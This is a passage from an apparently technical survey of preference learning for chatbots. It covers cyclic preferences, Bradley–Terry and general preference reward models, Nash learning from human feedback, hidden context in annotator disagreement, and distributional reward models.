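5. Simulate 1,000 datasets from the curve, with the same number of judgements per pair, and compute the average shortfall in each. If almost none of them reaches the observed value, noise around one ordering is an unlikely explanation.
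6. Repeat the test within each wording and order, in case pooling them created the effect.

As with the loop test, data can fail this test without containing a cycle. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. The shortfall is 13 percentage points, but the majorities still agree on the order A, B, C. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) make the same point about misfit in general, that a cycle appears only when the cyclic part of the data outweighs the part that follows a ranking.

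Uneven noise can also make win rates break the condition, even when one fixed ordering lies behind them. This can happen when annotators' impressions of some answers vary much more than their impressions of others, a possibility Thurstone allowed for.

### Seven language models and their orderings

Chawla and colleagues ran the test on seven language models with downloadable weights. Each model compared 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit (from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about self-driving cars), which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders.

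The models failed the test almost everywhere, even when the wording and order were held fixed. The size of the failure varied widely. The average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. In one of the clearer cases, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

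The researchers' explanation is Condorcet's, moved inside a single model. On each question the model behaves as if it first drew one of several complete orderings at random and then answered from that one. The chance that i beats j is then

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

where π_k is the chance of drawing ordering k, θ_ik is item i's score in that ordering, and α_k is the chance that the model just tosses a coin. To check that the extra orderings weren't merely fitting noise, the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture did as well as one Bradley–Terry ordering or better in most cases. The gains were largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

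Some of the orderings make sense. In the human Moral Machine data, one ordering accounts for 59% of choices and spares children and pregnant women, while a second accounts for 26% and spares doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has only one ordering on these dilemmas, which resembles the first human ordering. Other orderings look like confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues accept that a mixture can reflect either different values or persistent mistakes, so a developer can't assume that an extra ordering is a point of view worth keeping.

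The mixture also leaves some of the failures unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit settled on a single ordering. One of these was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 7.7 points. Something other than multiple orderings must explain that difference, and uneven or correlated noise is an obvious candidate. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate correlated noise from multiple orderings. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 14B appeared to have 4.9 orderings on the moral dilemmas, close to the fit's maximum of five, and on artificial data the method became unreliable at five.

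### How common cycles are

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had AI models judge answers from the UltraFeedback dataset and counted a cycle whenever a model preferred A to B and B to C but didn't prefer A to C. The rate was 10.8% for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for Llama-3-70B. On instruction following alone, the rates were 8.5% and 6.0%.

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so these judges are much more consistent than chance. Their cycle rates don't establish that the judges have cyclic preferences, because choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with win rates of 73%, 73% and 88%, form a cycle by accident about 13% of the time. Separating accidental cycles from systematic ones requires repeated judgements of the same triple.

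Cycles in AI judgements matter most when a benchmark compares every chatbot with the same baseline, because the ranking then depends on which baseline is chosen. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests the alternative of comparing each of 20 chatbots with every other. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

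Published rates of cycles in human judgements of chatbot answers are hard to find. The nearest measurement comes from Xing's loop-based test on Chatbot Arena votes. Xing separated the log-odds into a part that some set of scores could reproduce and a part that circulates around loops. The circulating part made up 4.2% of the total, compared with about 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. No single loop of three chatbots stood out, and counting ties as half wins weakened the result (p = 0.06). The votes pool many people and prompts, so they can't show how often one person's judgements of three answers form a cycle.

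Evidence from outside chatbot research is mixed. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* lists four studies that report intransitive choices by people, the earliest by Tversky in 1969 and the latest from 2021. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), which examines elections, a video game and ratings of jokes, describes large amounts of intransitivity as rare in pairwise competitions.

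### Models that can hold a cycle

The simplest model that can represent a cycle takes both answers as input and outputs the probability that the first is preferred. Its predictions for different pairs don't have to fit any ranking. Munos, Valko and colleagues note a second advantage, which is that given enough data, the model's predictions don't depend on how often each pair was compared, while Bradley–Terry scores do.

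The drawback of a pair-input model is that it requires more computation. For 100 answers, a reward model runs 100 times, once per answer, while a pair-input model runs 4,950 times, once per pair. The pair-input model's result may also depend on the order of the two answers, and checking both orders doubles the number of runs.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, get round this with what they call the General Preference Model. It reads each answer once and gives it a list of numbers instead of a single one. In the smallest version each answer gets two numbers, which one can draw as an arrow on a flat page. If A's arrow is (a₁, a₂) and B's is (b₁, b₂), the log-odds that A beats B are

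$$s(A,B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1 = |a|\,|b|\,\sin(\theta_B-\theta_A)$$

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows and θ_A and θ_B their angles. Swapping A and B only changes the sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two predictions always add up to 100%. A beats B whenever B's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's.

For rock-paper-scissors, take three arrows of length 1 at equal angles.

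| Answer | Angle | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

For A against B, the formula gives 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, so A wins 70% of the time. By the same calculation, B has a 70% chance against C, and C has a 70% chance against A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these win rates would give all three answers equal scores and predict 50% for every pair. The full model multiplies the formula's result by a factor that depends on the prompt, so it can represent stronger or weaker cycles.

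Ordinary scores are the special case in which every arrow has the form (r, 1), and the formula reduces to r_A − r_B. With more numbers per answer, the model adds up several of these two-number terms, and with enough terms it can represent any set of log-odds.

The two-number version fails when one answer is plainly better than three others that form a cycle. To beat all three, its arrow would need all of theirs within the half-turn anticlockwise from it, but arrows that form a cycle spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding more numbers helps in some cases but that, for any fixed quantity of numbers, some cycles still leave no room for such a winner. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part:

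$$s(A,B) = (r_A - r_B) + (a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1)$$

Suppose A, B and C each have a score of 0 and keep their arrows, while a fourth answer D has a score of 3 and any arrow of length 1. The cyclic part can shift a contest by at most 1, so D beats each of the others at least 88% of the time, while A, B and C still beat one another in a cycle.

### What the richer models gain

Zhang and colleagues reported perfect accuracy for the General Preference Model on cyclic data, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley–Terry model. They built the cycles from ratings of several qualities, labelling one pair by honesty, for example, and the next by helpfulness. No annotator produced these cycles, so the result shows only that the model can learn cycles when the data contain them.

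On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the General Preference Model also beat the Bradley–Terry model, by 7.4 points with a small language model and by 1.3 points with a larger one. Huang and colleagues retrained all three kinds of reward model and tested them on RewardBench 2. The table shows the best version of each.

| Reward model | Readings for 100 answers | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
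|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 100 | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference Model | 100 | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Hybrid | 100 | 57.63 | 70.95 |

The hybrid leads the next-best model by 1.23 points on Gemma-2B and by 0.85 on Llama-3.1-8B. It needs almost no extra compute because it outputs only a few more numbers per reading. The General Preference Model scores about the same as Bradley–Terry.

The hybrid's lead probably has little to do with cycles. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can pick the one correct answer out of four, which requires a good ranking. Huang and colleagues point to the benchmark's 102 prompts with several correct answers, where the hybrid scored 74.51% and both rivals 73.53%, but that is a difference of one prompt. The lead is also about as large as the differences between versions of the hybrid. When the researchers removed parts of the Llama version one at a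 time, the score changed by up to a point, and two of the reduced versions scored higher than the best complete one.

Results from training chatbots are equally hard to attribute to cycles. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on scalar rewards and on the General Preference Model, then compared their answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. With the larger reward model, the General Preference Model policy had a higher final win rate than the scalar policy (41.5% vs. 38.6%), but its average answer was also longer (3,249 vs. 1,969 tokens, or word pieces). After a correction for length, its win rate was lower than the scalar policy's (39.0% vs. 40.4%).

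Huang and colleagues did better after the same kind of correction. They trained their best policy on the ordinary score alone at first, then gradually added the cyclic part. It beat a policy trained on the full hybrid throughout by 1.75 points. By their formula, the cyclic part had reached only 42% of its normal weight in the third round of training, while the ordinary score was at 158% of its own.

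### What to optimise when no answer is best

If the data do contain a cycle, "train the policy to give the best answer" has no meaning, because some other answer beats each one. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose looking for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

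Here π and π′ are two policies that each answer the same prompt, and P is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer from π. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player gains by changing only their own. A solution always exists if policies may randomise, and no opponent beats an equilibrium policy more than half the time.

In rock-paper-scissors with 70% win rates, a policy that always gives A loses 70% of the time to one that always gives C. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time and wins exactly half its contests against any other policy. When the three win rates differ, the equilibrium gives each answer in proportion to the margin above 50% in the contest between the other two. In the example from the discussion of misfit, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The margins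 are 23, 23 and 10 points, so the equilibrium gives A 41% of the time, B 18% and C 41%. The policy trained on Bradley–Terry scores gave A 83% of the time and C 2.5%.

A policy trained only to beat its own latest version may never reach the equilibrium, because it can cycle forever from A to C to B and back to A. Its average over time may settle down, but using that average would mean storing many old versions of a huge model. Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, which trains the policy against a blend of its current and original versions, so that the latest version itself converges. They prove this for policies that keep a separate probability for every answer, which a language model doesn't do. They also add RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the original policy, which guarantees that there is only one equilibrium (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026).

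Several successors simplify the search. One, SPPO, raises each answer's probability according to its win rate against the current policy's answers. Raheja and Pochhi single out another, EGPO, because the latest policy it produces also converges.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than RLHF does. They imagine three types of people, in almost equal numbers, whose combined preferences form a cycle. RLHF without a penalty gives everyone the same answer, and a tiny change in the proportions of the three types changes which answer everyone gets, while the equilibrium hardly moves. Adding the penalty removes much of this contrast. For example, if one type makes up 31.3% of people and the others 34.3% each, RLHF with β = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities, gives the three answers probabilities of 40%, 33% and 27%.

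The equilibrium protects minorities only when there is a cycle. If 51% of people prefer A to every other answer, the equilibrium without a penalty gives A every time. It also doesn't account for how much is at stake. In the earlier example of three strategies and three queries, it would always choose strategy A over the more valuable strategy C.

### What a randomising chatbot means for its users

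Each user sees one draw from the mixture. Two people who ask about their headaches may get different advice, and so may one person who asks twice. This is harmless if the answers differ only in tone, but if one of them leaves out the warning about kidney disease, the policy will omit it for a fixed share of the people who need it. If a cycle arose because annotators missed a wrong dose in one comparison, the equilibrium policy will still give the wrong dose some of the time. Developers should therefore remove answers that fail a safety check before looking for an equilibrium among the rest.

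Even when every answer is acceptable, randomising doesn't make users happier on average. If a policy always gives A, one of the nurse, the parent and the patient gets their first choice, one gets their second and one gets their third. Giving each answer a third of the time gives everyone an equal chance of their first, second or third choice, which is fairer but no better in total. A chatbot that asked how much detail the user wanted, or could tell from the conversation, might give all three their first choice.

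## Handling context and disagreement that the labels leave out

The judgements of the nurse, the parent and the patient formed a cycle only because the data didn't record who had made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model. It may be the annotator's identity or the standard they applied, as when some annotators look for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. It may also be a circumstance such as fatigue or interface design, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists along with culture and expertise among the things that change people's judgements. Ordinary noise, such as random slips, is also hidden context.

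### A small cost to many and a large benefit to few

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Some of the answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but perhaps 80% of the customers come from high-income families. To put numbers on the case, suppose the information is worth 10 to a low-income student and costs everyone else 1 in wasted reading. Its average value is

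$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$$

Mentioning the grant is better on average, but 80% of comparisons favour the answer that leaves it out. A Bradley–Terry model therefore gives that answer a reward 1.39 higher. If β is 0.1 and the two answers start out equally likely, the trained policy leaves the grant out about a million times for every time it mentions it.

This is an instance of a general theorem. If annotators compare every pair equally often and the reward model can give any answer any score, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, or average win rate. The proof uses the fact that the best fit makes each answer's predicted total wins equal its actual total. Suppose A has more total wins than B but its score is no higher. The model then predicts that A does no better than B against any other answer and wins at most half of its comparisons with B. A's predicted total therefore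 can't exceed B's, which contradicts the actual totals, so A must have the higher score.

The Borda count can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example from the same paper, three answers have these values.

| Answer | Value to annotators | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 to 90%, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
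| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

Answer A beats B and C 60% of the time each, but B ranks first because it beats C 90% of the time. Without the comparisons involving C, A would rank first. A developer who models the win rates directly can use another voting rule, such as counting how many other answers each one beats more than half the time, which puts A first.

The fitted scores rank answers by average value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer. Careless clicks may roughly meet this condition, but the grant doesn't, because its value varies much more from student to student than the value of most advice.

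In general, no algorithm can recover average value from comparisons alone. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, answer B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Half of each population prefers B, so the two produce the same comparison data, even though B is better than A on average in the first and worse in the second. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof works the same way, with prompts in place of people.

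Their remedy also applies here. If annotators state values on a common scale, fitting scores to those values by least squares recovers the average. But an average gives a lot of weight to people with the most extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

The Borda count can also reward annotators who misreport their preferences. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who favour B claim to prefer C to A, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

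### Predicting a spread of scores

Since comparisons can't recover the average, Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect where hidden context matters. Their distributional reward model outputs a spread of possible scores for each answer, meant to show how the answer's value varies with the hidden context. Unlike uncertainty from a shortage of data, this variation may remain as the data grow.

The mean-and-variance form gives each answer a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted win rate is

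$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded click. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 3 instead, the figure falls to 63%. A close split can therefore come from similar means or from a wide spread.

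The categorical form gives each answer a probability for every score in a fixed set, ten in the experiments. The chance that A beats B is the total probability of the combinations in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. This form can put half the probability at the bottom of the scale and half at the top, which a bell curve can't do.

Both forms yield a measure of how much hidden context there is in a dataset:

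$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the means across answers}}{\text{variance of the means}+\text{average variance within an answer}}$$

The value is near 1 when the answers themselves explain nearly all the variation in scores, and it falls as unrecorded factors explain more of it.

A developer can also use the spread to choose answers cautiously by ranking them on a low quantile. The 1% quantile is the score that an answer exceeds in 99% of contexts, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ. A harmful answer with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 gets −1.33. A refusal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3 gets −0.20, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

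### The 2023 experiment

The researchers tested this by pooling Bai and colleagues' separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could use the prompt to determine which standard to apply. To hide this context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

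They then scored 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained one safe answer and one harmful one.

| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
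| Mean-and-variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The fall from 25.1% to 13.4% amounts to 22 pairs of answers. The cautious choice accounted for all of it, since the categorical model did worse than the ordinary one when judged by its means. On the helpfulness test, which used ordinary prompts, accuracy was two points lower than the ordinary model's.

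The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical model's values, in the same order, were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because an r² of 0.53 occurred with mixed standards in one model and a single standard in the other, r² is more useful for comparing datasets under the same model than as an absolute measure.

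Choosing by a low quantile works better for avoiding harmful answers than for the student-aid case. If leaving the grant out counts as 0 for everyone, mentioning it has a 1% quantile of −1, so the rule favors leaving it out. But mentioning it could equally count as 0. Leaving it out would then be worth −10 to low-income students, and the rule would favor mentioning it. People's choices don't show which zero is right, because adding the same amount to all of one person's values doesn't change any of that person's choices (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Correlated Reward Models*).

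Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a smoother cautious score from the spread:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr]$$

Here β is the weight of RLHF's penalty. A large β brings the score close to the average, and a small one brings it close to the worst case. If leaving the grant out scores 0, mentioning it scores 0.43 at β = 10 and −0.98 at β = 0.1. Developers normally choose β to control how far the policy moves, but it would then also determine whether students hear about the grant.

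### Distributional models since then

The disagreement in the 2023 experiment was artificial. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied real disagreement, using individual judgements from two public datasets: MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them felt strongly.

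The researchers read a sample of these disagreements and could assign more than one cause to each. The length of the answers contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an ambiguous prompt contributed to about a fifth of the cases in each dataset. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Most of the disagreement was therefore about taste or what the user meant, and more careful annotators wouldn't remove it.

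The original mean-and-variance model predicted annotators' preferences only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65% to 68% for Bradley–Terry models. Zhang and colleagues raised its accuracy to match the Bradley–Terry models by training on ties and on the strength of each preference, and by letting the two answers' scores rise and fall together across annotators. Given one divisive pair and one other, the new version rated the divisive pair as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, where chance is 50%. A categorical model trained on five-point ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2. Using small gaps between Bradley–Terry scores to identify divisive pairs was no better than guessing.

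AI annotators don't reveal these splits either. An AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the divisive MultiPref pairs, about as often as in the pairs people agreed on (73%).

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out another weakness of the mean-and-variance form. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged, so comparisons don't fix the size of the spread. They add two coarse labels per answer, which say whether it is better than "bad" and whether it is "good". If the thresholds for these labels are τ₁ and τ₂, the chance that an answer passes threshold k is

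$$q_k=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu-\tau_k}{\sigma}\right)$$

The chances of passing two different thresholds are enough to solve for μ and σ. With thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passes the lower one 69% of the time instead, its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2.

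In one experiment with MultiPref, the labels raised accuracy on RewardBench to 82.1%, from 71.7% for the Bradley–Terry model and 73.2% for the plain mean-and-variance model. But accuracy on a benchmark of human preferences fell to 56.3%, from 59.3% for the Bradley–Terry model. With the HelpSteer3 dataset, accuracy rose on both benchmarks. Existing AI models supplied the coarse labels, so part of the gain may come from those models' knowledge of what a good answer looks like. Labels from a single AI model also give little information about how much people disagree.

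Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, make no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Their model starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step, guided by the prompt and the answer, to produce a set of scores. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution that can have several peaks.

They compared these spreads with repeated human ratings of the same answers in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the model gave separate peaks to 37.6% of the answers on which raters nearly agreed and to 63.2% of those that got both low and high ratings. The model has learned something about disagreement, but it gives separate peaks to so many answers on which raters nearly agreed that the peaks are weak evidence of disagreement about any single answer.

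Across several benchmarks, the diffusion model averaged 66.2, compared with 62.3 for a scalar model trained on the same data. A scalar model of the same size but trained on different data scored 76.9, which suggests that on these benchmarks the data matter more than the form of the output. Wang and colleagues also tried being cautious by subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean, but this gained less than 0.4 percentage points. Setting aside the 30% least certain cases helped much more, raising accuracy on one set of helpfulness comparisons from 80.8% to 88.1%. However, a scalar model can also set aside pairs with small score gaps.

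### What lies behind a split

Even an accurate spread doesn't show what caused it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish three explanations of a 50–50 split: people may fall into two stable camps, everyone may choose at random, or people may have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by collecting two more kinds of data.

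| Explanation | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees | "Cannot choose", if available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stable camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Random choices | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Real splits are usually mixtures. The size of the stable part, τ, is

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}})$$

where the two D's are the rates of disagreement in the second and third columns. If two annotators disagree 48% of the time and one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer 18% of the time, τ is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 annotators who each judge a pair twice, its standard error is about 0.1. That is expensive for a single pair, but a developer can pool many pairs to find out how much of a dataset's disagreement is stable.

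Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging out random variation, tailoring answers to groups with stable differences in preference, and asking the user or abstaining when people have no preference. They tested their method for telling these cases apart only on artificial data built to match the theory. The method assumes that an annotator's two answers to the same comparison are independent apart from their stable views, but a person who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which makes a random choice look like a stable preference. Stable disagreement can also come from error, as when an annotator misjudges the same drug dose both times.

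The spread of users' scores for each answer also doesn't show whether the same people get an answer they dislike every time. Suppose a conversation has two turns, and half the users are nurses and half are parents. If one group likes each answer and the other dislikes it, the spreads can be identical whether the parents dislike both answers or each group dislikes one.

| Reply | Value to nurses | Value to parents |
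|---|---|---|
| First turn | 1 | 0 |
| Second turn, option X | 1 | 0 |
| Second turn, option Y | 0 | 1 |

All three replies have the same spread, half 0 and half 1. But option X gives the nurses everything, while option Y gives each group something. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, therefore learn a set of complete reward functions, which should include one for each group. They start with many random candidates and shuffle the comparisons. They keep the candidates that get the first comparison right, then those that also get the second right, and so on until one is left, skipping any comparison that all remaining candidates get wrong. Each new shuffle puts different people's comparisons first and so favours different candidates. They then make small random changes to the selected candidates and repeat the process.

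### Finding types of annotator

A developer can't identify the groups with certainty from anonymous pairwise comparisons, however many they collect.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | All six orders, equally common | Half A, B, C and half C, B, A |
| Every pair | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Best of three | 33% each | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% |

The two populations produce identical pairwise data, but asking people to pick the best of the three distinguishes them. A chatbot that offered a choice between A and C would give everyone in the second population their favourite, while a third of the first population would still not get theirs.

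Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove this for a model in which people's values for the answers follow a joint normal distribution. Infinitely many patterns of correlation between the values fit any set of pairwise win rates. Best-of-three choices leave only one, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The link between the two kinds of data is simple:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C)=P(B \text{ beats } C)-P(B \text{ is best of three})$$

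If B beats C, then either the order is A, B, C or B is the best of the three. In the second population, this gives 50% − 0% = 50%.

Raheja and Pochhi state that pairwise data can't identify types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues about DPO.

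Some developers already collect such rankings but discard what they show about types. The loss for InstructGPT's reward model, for example, split each contractor's ranking into separate pairs, so two populations with the same win rates would have produced the same scores even if their full rankings differed. Keeping the rankings whole requires no extra labeling. Attaching a code to each annotator also helps, because three pairwise choices by one person show which preferences that person holds together.

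Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' theory concerns a fixed list of answers that many people judge. Chatbot answers are nearly always new, so a reward model would have to generalise the pattern from one prompt to the next. Rankings collected once from each person also don't show that the types are stable, because the data would look the same if everyone in the second population switched between the two orders from day to day. Asking the same people again would show whether they switch.

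### Recording the context

When developers know the context, they can record it and give it to the reward model with the prompt and the answer. The score r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, z), where z might be the annotator's income group or the version of the instructions. In the student-aid case, the reward model would learn that low-income students want the grant information and others don't, and the chatbot could ask students which group they are in. If z is the quality that the annotator was judging, the model in effect keeps a separate score for each quality.

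*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes using information about annotators either to give people different reward functions or to estimate how closely each person's choices follow a shared one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) takes the second approach and lets reliability vary with context to account for different levels of expertise. This makes sense for drug doses, where a pharmacist's judgement should count for more. It would be a mistake in the student-aid case, where the shared scores follow the majority and low-income students would look unreliable for disagreeing with it.

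Privacy limits what developers can record, because people often don't want to disclose the facts that best explain a disagreement, such as income or illness. Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgements behind their two datasets without personally identifying information. Leaving it out protects the annotators but makes it harder for others to learn who disagrees with whom.

Comparisons also cover some groups of people poorly. Five characteristics with three levels each define 243 groups, so 30,000 comparisons would give each group about 123 if they were spread evenly. With an uneven spread, rare combinations would get almost none. Statistical models can share information between groups, for instance by assuming that a few underlying tastes explain most of the differences, but they can't supply the views of people the developer never recruited.

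The chatbot also needs the context when it answers. If it can't determine whether a student has a low income, its answer still has to balance the interests of low-income students against those of other students. Comparisons within each group don't show that the information helps one group by 10 units and hurts the other by only 1.

Some context is easy and harmless to record, including the version of the instructions, the date, the order of the answers and the layout of the form. A developer can use the date, for example, to check whether judgements have changed during a project. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends periodic audits and calibration tasks for this kind of drift.

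### The other answers on the screen

The other answers an annotator sees are also part of the context. The Bradley–Terry model, when applied to three or more options, implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available. A well-known counterexample about red and blue buses, which Cherapanamjeri and colleagues trace to Gérard Debreu in 1960, also applies to chatbot answers. Suppose half of annotators want a short answer and half want a detailed one. Answers A and B are detailed and almost identical, and C is short. Every pair splits 50–50, so the model predicts that annotators who see all three will choose each one a third of the time. But half would choose C, and the other half would be split between A and B.

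Everyone in that example has fixed tastes, but in the decoy effect, an extra option changes people's tastes. Suppose annotators split 50–50 between a detailed answer, A, and a short one, B. The developer then adds a copy of A with one warning missing. The copy is worse than A and barely shorter, so hardly anyone should choose it, but it can make A look better. If A now gets 60% of the choices, no mixture of fixed rankings can explain the result, because with fixed rankings, adding an option can't increase the share of people who choose an existing one.

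Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found violations of independence in many datasets, though both decoys and similar options, like the two detailed answers, can cause them. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) presents a model of choice in which an analyst can infer a person's underlying preference from how relative choice frequencies change between menus of two and three options.

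The proof that best-of-three questions identify correlated tastes assumes that a third answer doesn't change how people value the other two, and decoys can violate that assumption. Several answers sampled from the same chatbot may well include a decoy in the form of a weaker near-copy of a good answer. To check for this, a developer can take some pairs of answers and randomly assign annotators to see each pair either alone or with a third answer. If adding the third answer raises either original answer's share of the choices by more than chance would explain, the developer shouldn't treat the three-way choices as coming from fixed rankings.

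## Eliciting values that concern the whole pattern of decisions

Some values depend on how a chatbot answers other users, which an annotator can't see on the screen. Suppose one user asks for a joke about the prime minister and another asks for a joke about the leader of the opposition. The chatbot can write each joke or politely decline. An annotator who cares about even-handedness would accept either response to each request, but would object if the chatbot joked about one politician and refused to joke about the other.

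| Policy | Prime minister | Opposition leader | Even-handed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joke | Joke | Yes |
| 2 | Refusal | Refusal | Yes |
| 3 | Joke | Refusal | No |
| 4 | Refusal | Joke | No |

No set of scores can express this preference. A policy's total is the score of its reply to the first request plus the score of its reply to the second. Together, policies 1 and 2 use each of the four possible replies once, as do policies 3 and 4, so the two pairs have the same combined total. Policies 1 and 2 therefore can't both score higher than policies 3 and 4.

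Equal treatment of men and women with the same symptoms has the same structure. Other values concern shares, such as how a charity divides its aid between regions. Still others concern variety, such as not telling every child the same bedtime story. Checking any of these values takes many answers. To measure social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) samples 25 responses to each version of a prompt. When separate prompts ask about two targets, the score is the difference between the targets' shares of "Yes" answers, because a high share for one target may only mean that the model answers yes to most questions.

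### Separable and inseparable priorities

Flanigan and Si use the word "priority" for any one standard by which a person ranks whole decision rules, where a rule specifies an output for every input. To work out what a priority implies for a single comparison, they hold the rule's behaviour on all other inputs fixed, call that the background, and change only the output in question. The gap in favour of output A over output B is

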